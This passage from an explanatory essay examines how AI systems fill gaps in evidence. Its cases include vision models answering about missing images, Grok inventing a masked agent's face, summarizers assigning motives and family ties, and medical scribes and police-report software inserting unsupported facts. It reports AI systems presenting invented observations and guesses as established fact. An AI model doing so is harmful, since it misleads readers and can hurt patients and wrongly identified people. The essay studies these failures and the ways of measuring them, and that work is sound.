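Some of the remaining answers were not mirages. Han and colleagues' prompt required an answer, and they did not count empty replies or guesses with a warning about the missing image as admissions. Empty replies were a particular problem with Claude Opus 5.5, which returned 500 empty refusals even when it received the images.

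The table also shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Without images, Gemini 4 Argon gets 31.4% of the questions right and GPT-6 Astra only 19.9%, partly because any response that the image is missing counts as wrong. If we exclude those responses for both models, including 536 from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was right about 38% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon about 32%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer Gemini 4 Argon, even though it hardly ever reports that the image is missing.

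A system can detect a missing file by counting the attachments, but blank or unrelated images are harder to detect. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found mirage rates of 57–75% when the visual evidence was missing or irrelevant. They cut the rate to 7.5% by using a separate image-reading model to check whether the picture matched the question before releasing an answer.

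Training can also lower mirage rates. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a drop from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The trained models no longer described blank images. They still made errors with wrong images from the right field, such as another patient's scan, and sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

### When only part of the evidence is missing

The cropped photograph of the woman is subtler than a failed upload, because the model receives a real source that lacks one fact. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni tested 16 models on such gaps in August 2026. They used a physics simulator to build 1,404 pairs of cases, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair.

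In 202 pairs, the two videos are identical except that a wall hides the outcome in one of them. In another 500, one video stops too early to answer the question. For example, it ends while dice are still tumbling, and the question asks which colour ends up on top. The other 702 pairs keep the same video and change the question, sometimes by asking about a ball that isn't there, so only half the pairs test for missing visual evidence. The models recognised the impossible questions about four times as often as they recognised gaps in the video.

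A useful score must reward a model for answering when it can as well as for declining when it can't. Pramono and colleagues call theirs the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions it declines, and false abstention is the share of answerable ones it declines. GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, had an accuracy of 72%, correct abstention of 18% and false abstention of 0.7%:

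0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007) ≈ 0.125

The published score is 0.126, because it averages the scores from four groups of pairs. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

Pramono and colleagues ran the test with a standard prompt and again with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Each cell in the table gives the result with the standard prompt, then with the instruction.

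| Model | Correct abstention | False abstention | PECS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

The best score was 0.292 under the standard prompt and 0.568 with the instruction. When a wall hid the outcome, GPT-5 Pro declined 10.7% of the time under the standard prompt and 82.7% with the instruction, so it could correctly decline in many cases where it normally answered. The standard prompt may have discouraged declining, since it described the output as real-time guidance for a robot and called for a final answer. But the instruction also led Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to decline a quarter of the answerable questions.

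These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so we can't use their scores to judge the best systems of December 2026. Han and colleagues' results suggest that newer models would also differ widely, but removing every image is a different test from hiding one event.

An answer to an unanswerable question isn't always fabricated. If a ball rolls left behind a wall, "It probably came out on the left" may be a fair default inference. But when Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 failures from each of six Gemini and Qwen models, they found that 87–99% included invented observations. A model might claim to have seen the ball come out, for instance, so the reader can't tell that the answer depends on a guess about what happened behind the wall.

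Longer reasoning did not reliably stop models from answering when the evidence was missing. In 24% of the failures that Pramono and colleagues examined, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in its written reasoning but still gave an answer. Overall, it declined unanswerable questions less often than the version without reasoning.

### What a probe can establish

*TRAPSBench* says in its subtitle that models "encode but fail to express" restraint. If this is right, a model that invents what happened behind a wall has some internal record that the evidence is missing, and developers need only find a way to make that record affect the answer.

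Pramono and colleagues looked for this record with linear probes. While a model processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs a score:

score = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b were chosen so that unanswerable cases scored higher than answerable ones. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random unanswerable case scores higher than a random answerable one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

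To check that the probe had not just learned to recognise walls, Pramono and colleagues trained it on one kind of missing evidence and tested it on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, a probe trained on hidden outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on impossible questions about falling balls and dice, where no wall hides anything. It worked about as well when they kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered when it should have declined. These results are good evidence that the probe detects a signal distinct from both the wall and the model's decision to decline.

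The 0.91 is a best case, though. Pramono and colleagues reported the score from whichever of 37 layers worked best on the test cases, which makes the scores somewhat too high. For other combinations of training and test cases in the same model, the score was as low as 0.57.

A probe may also extract information that the model does not use. The shadows in the photograph of the woman might reveal the time of day, and a classifier could learn to infer it from the pixels, but that would not show that the camera used the time of day for anything.

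To find out whether the signal affects answers, Pramono and colleagues changed it. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers for unanswerable and answerable cases, which gives a direction v. While the model was writing, they moved its numbers along that direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the size and sign of the push. With the instruction to admit ignorance, a positive push raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 54%, and a negative push lowered its abstention on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. Under the standard prompt, the positive push had almost no effect. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt blocks a signal that the instruction lets through. They found weaker blocking in Gemma 4 E4B and none in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, another small open model.

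The pushes show that this direction can cause the model to decline, but not that it represents missing evidence, since the positive push made the model decline questions that the video answered. Discussing a similar experiment of their own, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) note in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* that steering a model in some direction does not prove that the unmodified model uses that direction to judge whether a question is answerable.

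A test of three small models shows why a refusal is weak evidence that a model has recognised a gap. None of the questions could be answered from the images provided. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19–45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised refusals by 18–41 points. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse.

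Other probes predict errors before a model writes anything. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and reached an AUROC of up to 0.93. Their 10,000 questions came from six existing tests, some of which contain many trick questions. A probe could therefore do well partly by recognising the type of question a model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the evidence in a particular picture.

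The experiments support a modest version of the claim: some small open models carry a signal that separates many answerable cases from unanswerable ones, and changing it changes how often they decline to answer. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal numbers of the largest closed models, so it is unknown whether those models have such a signal. A developer could still use a probe that reads the signal to hold back doubtful answers for a second check, even without settling what the signal means.

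### A face for a masked man

Image generators can also fill a gap with invented evidence. On 7 January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users uploaded stills from a bystander's video and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Grok filled in part of his face. Several versions circulated, including one in which he was smiling.

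A name began to circulate with the pictures. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of anger. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and resembled the generated face. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of Minneapolis's main newspaper. Reporters later identified the agent as someone else, whose face did not match the generated picture, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026).

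A viewer can infer by default that there is a nose, a mouth and a chin under the mask, but can't infer their shape. Grok had to give them a shape anyway, because a picture of an uncovered face has to show a particular chin. A written description can just state that a mask covers it.

The result looked convincing, but that is no reason to think it resembled the agent. Let V be the visible part of the original picture and G the generated face, and suppose that either of two men, A and B, could be the agent. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing G are

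P(A | V, G) / P(B | V, G) = [P(A | V) / P(B | V)] × [P(G | V, A) / P(G | V, B)]

Grok made G from the visible part, the user's request and what it had learned from other pictures. It had no access to the face under the mask, so it was equally likely to produce G whether the agent was A or B. The last ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. Any evidence about who he was, such as his eyes or his build, was already in the original still.

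An exception would be if Grok had recognised the man from his eyes and reproduced his face from photographs in its training data, but the mismatch with his real face counts against that. Naming a suspect in the request could also influence the picture, but the picture would then reflect the user's suspicion and add no evidence for it.

A visible mistake can warn people that a picture is unreliable, but the unmasked face had no obvious flaw. By contrast, when someone used AI later that month to sharpen a blurred still of another shooting in Minneapolis, the result included an agent with no head.

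The resemblance to the shop owner was no evidence against him either. If one man in 10,000 looked enough like a generated face to convince strangers (an invented figure), a country with about 130 million adult men would have roughly 13,000 lookalikes. People who search for a match are therefore likely to find one, whoever was behind the mask.

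## What summaries infer from conversations and recordings

Conversations have gaps because people rarely tell each other what they both already know, whereas a photograph omits a woman's legs because of where the frame ends. Anyone who summarises a conversation for an outsider has to fill those gaps or word the summary to avoid them.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) discusses messages between Greg and Betsy. Greg calls her "honey" and says he has to stay late at work. Betsy asks about Johnny, and Greg asks whether she could pick him up. She says she can't, because she is working long hours too and Tuesdays are Greg's days "in the kindergarten". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, summarised this as a conflict over who would collect "their son Johnny".

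Neither Greg nor Betsy calls Johnny their son. The evidence for calling him that in a summary is that Greg calls Betsy "honey", they divide the days between them, and Johnny seems to be of kindergarten age. Most readers would make the same guess, but Johnny could also be a grandson, or a nephew who lives with them. Ferracane and colleagues call such an addition a circumstantial inference, because the conversation contains only circumstantial evidence for it. It is a default inference, and a later message about "your sister's boy" would defeat it.

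A reader of the messages also has to infer that today is Tuesday. Nobody says so, but Betsy's remark about Tuesdays would otherwise be irrelevant. The inference that Johnny is "their son" is less secure, because the conversation makes just as much sense if he is a nephew.

### Why nobody says who Johnny is

The idea of circumstantial inference draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, published in 1975. According to this maxim, cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, Betsy asks Greg, "What about Johnny?" If she had asked, "What about our son Johnny?", Greg might have wondered why she was telling him that Johnny was their son.

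The maxim explains why Betsy left out the relationship, but an outsider can't use it to infer what the relationship is. She would also have left it out if Johnny were a nephew, since Greg would know that too. Her silence therefore doesn't favor either possibility, so all the support for "their son" has to come from the other clues.

Those clues can be ambiguous. In another dialogue, Peyton complains that Cameron has not brought a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." A model's summary described Peyton as a daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible and suggest that Cameron doesn't need to mention the relationship because both speakers know it. But people also call their partners "honey", and in Johnny's case the word is part of the evidence that Greg and Betsy are a couple.

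A summary can fill in who Johnny is or stay vague. "Greg and Betsy disagree about who will pick Johnny up from kindergarten" commits the writer to very little, and most readers would not miss the detail. Calling him "a child they both look after" adds only what their shared days support. If Betsy asked for the summary, it wouldn't need to explain who Johnny is.

Ferracane and colleagues think such inferences may be reasonable in everyday conversation. They contrast this with medicine, where inferring that a patient has diabetes from talk of blood sugar matters more than guessing a family tie. The diabetes inference may also be weaker, since doctors discuss blood sugar with many patients who do not have the disease.

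### Fewer blunders, more plausible guesses

To find out how common these inferences were, Ferracane and colleagues had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarise dialogues from two collections, one of chats that linguists had made up and one of spoken conversations. Two fact-checkers marked every passage that the dialogue contradicted or did not support. One of the researchers, a linguist, then sorted the errors by type.

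About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. An earlier study found inconsistencies in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries. About 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of those by BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarise.

Over half the errors by older models like BART were failures of logic, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not". A larger share of the newer models' errors were things a sensible person might have written, because the newer models made fewer logical errors, not because BART was more careful. GPT-4 and its error rate are long out of date, but even with better models it is still hard to decide whether "their son" is an error at all.

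The fact-checkers' instructions were to accept common knowledge and "logical inference", but to mark new information that relied on "external facts or deductions", so a checker could have either accepted or marked "their son". The two checkers' markings had an agreement score of 67%, where 100% would mean they had marked exactly the same passages.

Automatic checkers did worse. The researchers measured them by balanced accuracy:

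balanced accuracy = (share of faulty summaries caught + share of sound summaries passed) / 2

Four standard checkers scored between 40% and 50% on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, no better than a coin toss, which scores 50%. The best method, which gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, reached 70%, compared with 76% on summaries by older models. When it had to identify the exact words at fault, it found only about 31% of what the fact-checkers had marked.

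Some newer checkers ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. They group the answers by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy

SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. If seven of ten summaries call Johnny a son and three call him a nephew, the score is about 0.61. If all ten call him a son, the score is 0, and the checker has no reason to raise an alarm.

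Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that this second outcome can be very common. When the model hallucinated about financial texts they had built around easily confused names, its answers all had the same meaning in 99% of cases. The figure was only 39% on a set of ambiguous questions. Still, a model that makes a default inference once will probably make it again, so repetition is poor evidence that the source supports the inference.

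### Grading what a summary adds

Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses something in the document. For example, an article named Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London, and a model called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that isn't in the document. For example, another model changed the candidate Zac Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel".

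Either kind of hallucination can be true. Maynez and colleagues call the true ones factual hallucinations, and Cao, Dong and Cheung titled a 2022 paper *Hallucinated but Factual!* If Johnny really is Greg and Betsy's son, GPT-4's addition of "their son" might be one. But Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that "can be inferred from the document" without specifying how strong the inference must be, so "their son" isn't a hallucination if "inferred" is read generously.

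*FaithBench* might classify "their son" as "benign", a hallucination that readers would accept, or as "questionable", if people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination. A clear hallucination that readers would not accept is "unwanted".

When Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as consistent with the source and compared them with unwanted ones, the annotators' agreement was 0.679, still below the 0.748 they reached on the clearest labels.

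Model rankings also depend on which grades of hallucination count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with at least one in 49% of its summaries. When questionable and benign additions counted too, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. The annotators expected readers to accept much of what it added. The best model for a developer who wants only what the document contains is therefore different from the best model for a developer who welcomes helpful background.

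### Medical notes written by AI

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor checks and signs. Some of what it adds only changes the vocabulary. For example, when a patient complains of pain "after I eat", the scribe writes "postprandial pain".

How much of a summary counts as hallucination depends heavily on the rule used to judge it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check notes from 100 consultations. When the judge had to flag everything that nobody had stated explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found, when the judge could accept medical paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences and was given medical reference data.

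Part of that fall is easy to defend. The strict judge had flagged "lisinopril" because the patient called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. But the second judge also accepted diagnoses that the doctor never named. In one sample consultation, a man who takes ibuprofen daily has a burning pain in his stomach. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining. The AI-written note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" under "Assessment".

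An ulcer is a sensible suspicion, but doctors record their own conclusions in the assessment section, so a later reader will assume that this doctor diagnosed one. The doctor had told the patient that they needed to do some tests. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a company in the field, argue that penalising such inferences could lead to incomplete and potentially dangerous notes. That is a fair reason to mention the ulcer, but the note can still mark it as a suspicion. Their own example of an acceptable inference reads "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), while the sample note has no "likely".

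Their scale also lacks a grade for weak inferences. It has five tiers, and it goes straight from reasonable inference to claims with "no inferential basis whatsoever". The same sample note shows what falls between them. The patient says that he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". The measure is

pack-years = packs smoked per day × years of smoking

so the note assumes exactly one pack a day. At half a pack, the figure would be 7.5. Nothing in the printed transcript indicates how much he smoked, although his smoking does make some figure above zero certain.

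The largest of these audits, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 on 142 consultations, many of them recorded with actors as patients. AI reviewers searched the 565 notes for errors, then two models tried to refute each error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

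About 23% of the surviving errors were omissions, but many others show defaults that the scribes should have dropped:

| What happened in the consultation | What a scribe wrote |
| --- | --- |
| The clinician explained that they could not examine the patient by telephone. | A physical examination section describing the rash |
| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. | A definite aspirin allergy |
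| A heart trace still had to be arranged. | The trace was performed in clinic that day. |
| The patient's name was inaudible. | "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand name |
| The pain "started yesterday". | A specific date in August 2026 |

In the first row, a rash that the patient had only described became something the doctor had observed, which a later reader would trust more. The allergy entry could directly harm the patient, who had chest pain and might have needed aspirin. The date is the most defensible entry, since a scribe that knows the day of the visit can work out yesterday's date. The scribes had no patient records, which might have supplied names and dates. When invented identities and dates are excluded from the count, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

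Fox and colleagues also used 115 of the notes to test how much the strictness of their review affected the count. Their usual procedure, which told the reviewing models to reject a suspected error if the note could be defended at all, flagged 27.8% of these notes. When one of the models was told to review as an informal reader would before signing, it flagged 96.5%. The two clinicians had also seen 13 suspected errors that the strict procedure had rejected, and judged all of them to be real errors. The 31.3% is therefore better read as a low count under a strict rule than as the true error rate.

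Reviewers found it hardest to confirm errors of certainty, where a scribe had written a plan or possibility as done or definite. Under the strict rule, they upheld only 4.5% of these suspected errors, compared with 32.2% of those in doses and measurements. Unlike checking whether a dose is right, confirming an error of certainty requires a judgement about how firmly the note could state something.

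Differences in what researchers count can also make similar results look far apart. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, both invented assumptions, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

so a small rate per sentence is compatible with an error in every third note. Doctors' own notes aren't free of additions either. In a vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues also cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

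An AI scribe must also work out who is speaking and about whom. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses safety complaints from clinicians who used them. Of these, 9.5% concerned misattribution and misidentification, including confusing a patient's history with a caregiver's or mistaking who was in the room. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where a draft contained "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about their history of cancer. Chemotherapy had come up in the conversation, but advising on it was outside the cardiologist's scope.

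### The police officer who became a frog

Police departments use similar software to draft reports from body-camera recordings, and officers then correct the drafts. In late 2025, police in Utah described a draft in which an officer had turned into a frog, an error they blamed on a film playing in the background. Accounts of the incident differ on almost all other details.

Heber City police chief Parker Sever told the earliest version to the city council in late October. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), he had heard about the incident from his son-in-law, who worked for the West Jordan police. Sever recalled reading the report, which also included a magic book that granted wishes.

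In December, a Heber City sergeant gave another version of the incident in FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog...* later identified the software as Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, and MotorBiscuit, a motoring site, reported that the incident happened during a traffic stop that officers had staged for reporters.

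| Account | Department | Film | Occasion | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief, in Park Record | West Jordan | "Like, 'Harry Potter'" | Before late October 2025 | Not named |
| Sergeant, in FOX 13 | Heber City | *The Princess and the Frog* | December 2025 | Not named |
| Techdirt | Heber City | *The Princess and the Frog* | December 2025 | Draft One |
| MotorBiscuit | Heber City | A film in the background | Staged traffic stop | Not named |

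Attributing the unusual report to the staged stop is almost certainly a mistake. FOX 13, whose reporter was there, describes the stop as a later test of whether the software would produce "another unusual report", and the software produced a fairly normal one. Techdirt names Draft One without giving evidence, and Heber City was also testing a rival product, Code Four. West Jordan did test Draft One, as KSL's *AI revolution* reports, so the name may be right if the incident happened there.

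The Heber City story seems more likely to be the West Jordan story retold, since Sever was telling it before Heber City began its own trial in early November. Two Utah departments could also each have had a frog report within a few months. A police chief and a sergeant both described such a draft and traced it to film dialogue, but neither Park Record nor FOX 13 reproduces the draft or the recording.

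If their explanation is right, the software applied a default that usually works. With s for a statement on the recording, the rule is:

Recorded(s) : AboutTheScene(s) / AboutTheScene(s)

People recorded by a body camera are mostly talking about what is happening around them, so that is a reasonable default assumption. A television in the room undercuts it, because a voice may belong to a character in a film, but doesn't prove that any particular sentence came from the film. The claim that a person turned into a frog also faces a rebutting defeater, since people do not turn into frogs. That should have been enough to block the sentence even if the software had no sign of a television.

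It is unclear which product was used, and therefore what evidence the software had. Draft One uses only the audio, so it would have had no image of a television. Code Four uses the video too. An Axon product manager told KSL that the company had instructed Draft One to stick to the facts of "what's been captured on camera". That instruction would not have helped, because the camera did capture the dialogue. A checker that compared the draft with a transcript might even have found support for the frog, but the recording did not support the inference that the dialogue described events at the scene.

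The frog in the report was also easy to notice. If the television had been showing a crime drama in which a character shouted that he had a gun, the same mistake would have put a plausible sentence into the report, and readers could not have spotted it from general knowledge. The officer who was in the room might be the only person able to correct it, but David Ferguson, who runs an association of Utah defence lawyers, warned in Park Record that reading an AI draft could alter an officer's memory of the event.

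Draft One has a setting that inserts obvious errors, which officers must remove before they can continue. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County considered the setting essential, but found that it reduced the time savings and decided not to keep the software after its trial. Heber City had not turned the setting on. The inserted errors can reveal that an officer has not read a draft, but an officer who removes them all may still miss a less obvious fabrication, such as an invented gun.

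Heber City later adopted AI report writing, and Sever rated the results above officers' earlier reports, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). Mistakes in a final report may be hard to trace because Draft One does not keep its original draft. EFF, a digital rights group, found that no record shows whether an error came from the officer or the software.

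## When a report may say why someone acted

An officer who was at the scene can correct a police report that describes a nonexistent gun. But if a summary gives the wrong reason for cancelling the supplier's contract, perhaps only the manager can correct it, and the manager may prefer to leave the mistake alone.

Motives are harder to infer than postures, partly because several can be true at once. If the woman behind the desk is sitting, she isn't standing. But the manager could have cancelled because of the critical article, the supplier's late deliveries and a cheaper offer from a competitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that the article played a part, a 50% chance that the deliveries did and a 40% chance that the cheaper offer did. These add up to 150% without any contradiction. If the three are also independent, the probability that only the article mattered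 is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18

"The article played a part" is then more likely true than false. "The manager cancelled because of the article" is probably false if readers take it to mean that the article was the only reason.

People also hide their motives. A manager who panicked over bad press might cite the price, and one who wanted to give the contract to a friend might blame the article. A reason written in the memo would therefore be evidence of the manager's motive, but it wouldn't settle the question the way a full-length photograph would settle the woman's posture.

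Often no available evidence settles why someone acted. A developer who wants to know how well a model guesses posture can take 1,000 full-length photographs, crop them at the chest and compare the model's guesses with the originals. Motives can't be tested this way, because the best available answer is usually what people later say about themselves. If a model writes that the manager "probably" cancelled because of the article, it is very hard to check whether such claims are right as often as "probably" suggests.

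### What reporters do about motives

Journalists have long had a rule that they should report what people say and do, attribute any account of why they did it, and be open about what they don't know. An editor taught the first part to Gilbert Cranberg when he began writing newspaper editorials. In *Tell Us What They Say, Not What They Think* (2006), Cranberg applied it to a New York Times editorial about George W. Bush, who had publicly consulted his generals about changing tactics in Iraq. According to the editorial, Bush was worried that his party would lose power in the coming congressional elections. Cranberg found this plausible, but thought it equally plausible that Bush was reacting to a month of heavy casualties. The editorial writers neither wrote "perhaps" nor explained how they knew what Bush was thinking.

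Cranberg also objected to news stories that open with "In a bid to achieve this or that", because the reporter seldom explains how they know the speaker's aim. A reader could easily miss that shorter phrases also assign a motive, as when a summarizer writes that the manager cancelled the contract "to protect the company's reputation" or "in response to" the article.

But he goes too far in calling a motive "unknowable unless the person reveals it". A reporter who sees someone run after a departing bus can write, without an interview, that the person wants to catch it. This is a strong default inference, because few other motives would explain the running. The rule is most useful when an action has several plausible explanations, as Bush's consultation and the manager's memo do.

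The news agency Reuters set out the second part of the rule in the April 2008 edition of its handbook. Reporters must give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact, is clearly in the public domain or describes something they witnessed. A reporter who watched the manager sign the memo could report the signing without a source, but not the reason for it. In a model story, the reporter writes that an imaginary country's central bank will cut interest rates "in an attempt to rekindle flagging economic growth", attributes this to a source familiar with the country's monetary policy, and quotes the source on what the bank's council thinks. Unnamed sources must either have direct knowledge of what they describe or represent an authority that does, so a trader's guess about the council's aims would not be enough.

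Reuters also tells reporters to name the source of an allegation first, as in "Gallic leader Vercingetorix accused Emperor Julius Caesar of genocide", rather than state the genocide as fact and name Vercingetorix at the end of the sentence. They must repeat the source each time they repeat a contentious claim. Otherwise, a model writing a long summary might attribute a motive in the first paragraph and treat it as established by the fifth.

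On the last part of the rule, a later Reuters guide, *Standards & Values*, tells journalists to "be explicit about what you don't know" and warns that words like "fears" and "hopes" can suggest they are taking sides. The 2008 handbook discourages "it was not known" because this often means only that the reporter does not know. After a bombing, for example, the bomber knows who planted the bomb, so Reuters prefers "Police said they did not know". Similarly, a summary of two documents can accurately say "The manager gave no reason in the memo", but "It is not known why the manager cancelled" claims too much, because the manager's colleagues may know.

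### The claim inside the word "lie"

A single word can also contain a claim about someone's intentions. In January 2017, Donald Trump told an audience at the CIA that the media had invented his feud with the intelligence agencies, although he had repeatedly criticised the agencies in public. Mary Louise Kelly, a reporter for the American public broadcaster NPR, told listeners that this was provably untrue but did not call it a lie, and many wanted to know why. She explained that the dictionary defines a lie as "a false statement made with intent to deceive", and that she could not see into Trump's head, according to GBH's *NPR And The Word 'Liar'* (2017).

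NPR's head of news, Michael Oreskes, supported Kelly, but partly for a different reason. He thought words like "lie" push listeners away. That would be a reason not to publish the conclusion even if Kelly had been sure of Trump's intent.

NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, received several hundred complaints. In her column (NPR, 2017), she defended generally avoiding the word "lie" but saw a strong case for using it very occasionally, especially when Trump repeated a claim despite extensive reporting that it was false. Oreskes agreed that repetition could eventually make intent obvious but would not say how much it would take. The New York Times had already used "lie" on its front page for Trump's claims about voter fraud. Its executive editor, Dean Baquet, said the newspaper could tell Trump's intent because he had made the same claim before (Poynter, 2017).

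Repetition is weaker evidence of a lie than it may seem. It makes an honest slip unlikely, but the speaker may still believe the claim and reject the corrections. To choose between deceit and sincere belief, we need the ratio

P(repeats the claim | means to deceive) / P(repeats the claim | believes it)

A stubborn believer may repeat a claim as often as a liar, in which case repetition doesn't help tell them apart. The subject of the claim can be better evidence of whether someone is lying. Trump could not observe how millions of people had voted, so he could have sincerely believed a false claim about it. He had made the remarks about the intelligence agencies himself, which makes an honest mistake harder to imagine, although he may not have thought of those remarks as a feud.

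Critics attacked NPR's standard from opposite directions. FAIR, a media watchdog group, found it impossibly strict in *NPR's No-Lie Policy and the Limits of Impartiality in the Trump Era* (2017). It quoted the journalist Sam Biddle, who pointed out that under NPR's definition people could accuse only themselves of lying. CEPR, a Washington think tank, wanted NPR to apply the standard more widely. That same week, an NPR report on the budget had stated that Republicans "believe" their tax plan would generate significant economic growth, though NPR's reporters could not know what Republicans believed either.

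CEPR's example is easy to fix by changing "believe" to "say". FAIR's objection is more serious, because a reporter who waits for certainty about intentions will never report any. But Kelly needed only evidence about this particular statement, such as a note in which Trump admitted that he had started the feud. She did not need certainty, just as a describer does not need it to write that a woman is sitting. Without such evidence, she could prove only that the statement was false, so that is what she reported.

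### Intent in court

One listener, John S. Cook, wrote to Jensen that courts have found intent to deceive in "far lesser circumstances". Courts can infer intent without a confession, based on what the accused did, said and knew at the time. In a criminal case, the evidence must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that it be more likely than not.

Cook's comparison answers the complaint that nobody can see into another person's head, since courts judge why people acted without doing so. But courts have better means of testing an inference than most reporters do. They can order people to hand over documents, lawyers can question witnesses, and the accused can offer another explanation before the verdict. A model that summarises a memo and a newspaper article can do none of this.

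A writer who gets a motive wrong may also end up in court. In its 2008 handbook, Reuters told its journalists to follow English defamation law wherever they worked, because it was stricter than most. "Imputations of dishonourable conduct or motives" were among the most common grounds for a claim. The court presumed that a damaging statement was false until the publisher proved it substantially true. Honest opinion about true facts had a separate defence. Truth and honest opinion are still defences, though Parliament rewrote both in 2013. If a summary states as fact that the manager dropped the supplier out of cowardice, its publisher might have to prove that cowardice was the reason.

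Newsrooms therefore label opinion. Reuters keeps its journalists' views out of news stories but lets named columnists express theirs in pieces clearly marked as separate, and expects those views to be well grounded. Readers can see from a label that they are getting someone's judgement, but the label provides no evidence for it. Cranberg made this complaint about a front-page "news analysis" in the New York Times, which listed several unattributed motives for Bush's call to put terrorism suspects on trial. He thought editors should question such claims as closely in analysis as in news.

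Machine summaries rarely have such labels. A user who asks a model why the manager probably cancelled can expect some conjecture, but one who asks for a summary will reasonably assume that any motive in it comes from the documents.

### Motives in machine summaries

Some developers have made the journalists' rule into a test. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) describe a method for checking summaries of academic papers at Elicit, a research software company. The method splits a summary into claims and uses a language model to check whether the source supports each one. In their example, a document describes how a government introduced a public transport policy, and the summary adds that the policy was meant to address sustainability. They count this as a hallucination unless the document explicitly gives sustainability as the goal.

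They are equally strict about other inferences. One summary reported a finding that immigration had reduced hospital waiting times, "suggesting" that policies affecting population could influence waiting times and costs. GPT-4, checking the summary, wrote that this "may be a reasonable inference" but marked it as unsupported. "Suggesting" was a poor way to mark the inference anyway, because readers could not tell whether the researcher or the model had drawn it.

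George and Stuhlmüller read about 100 of the strict verdicts and accepted every claim that GPT-4 had passed, but only 66% of its objections. Contractors who judged academic claims for the company reached only 38% agreement on which ones were unsupported. This low agreement suggests that a better model would not remove the difficulty.

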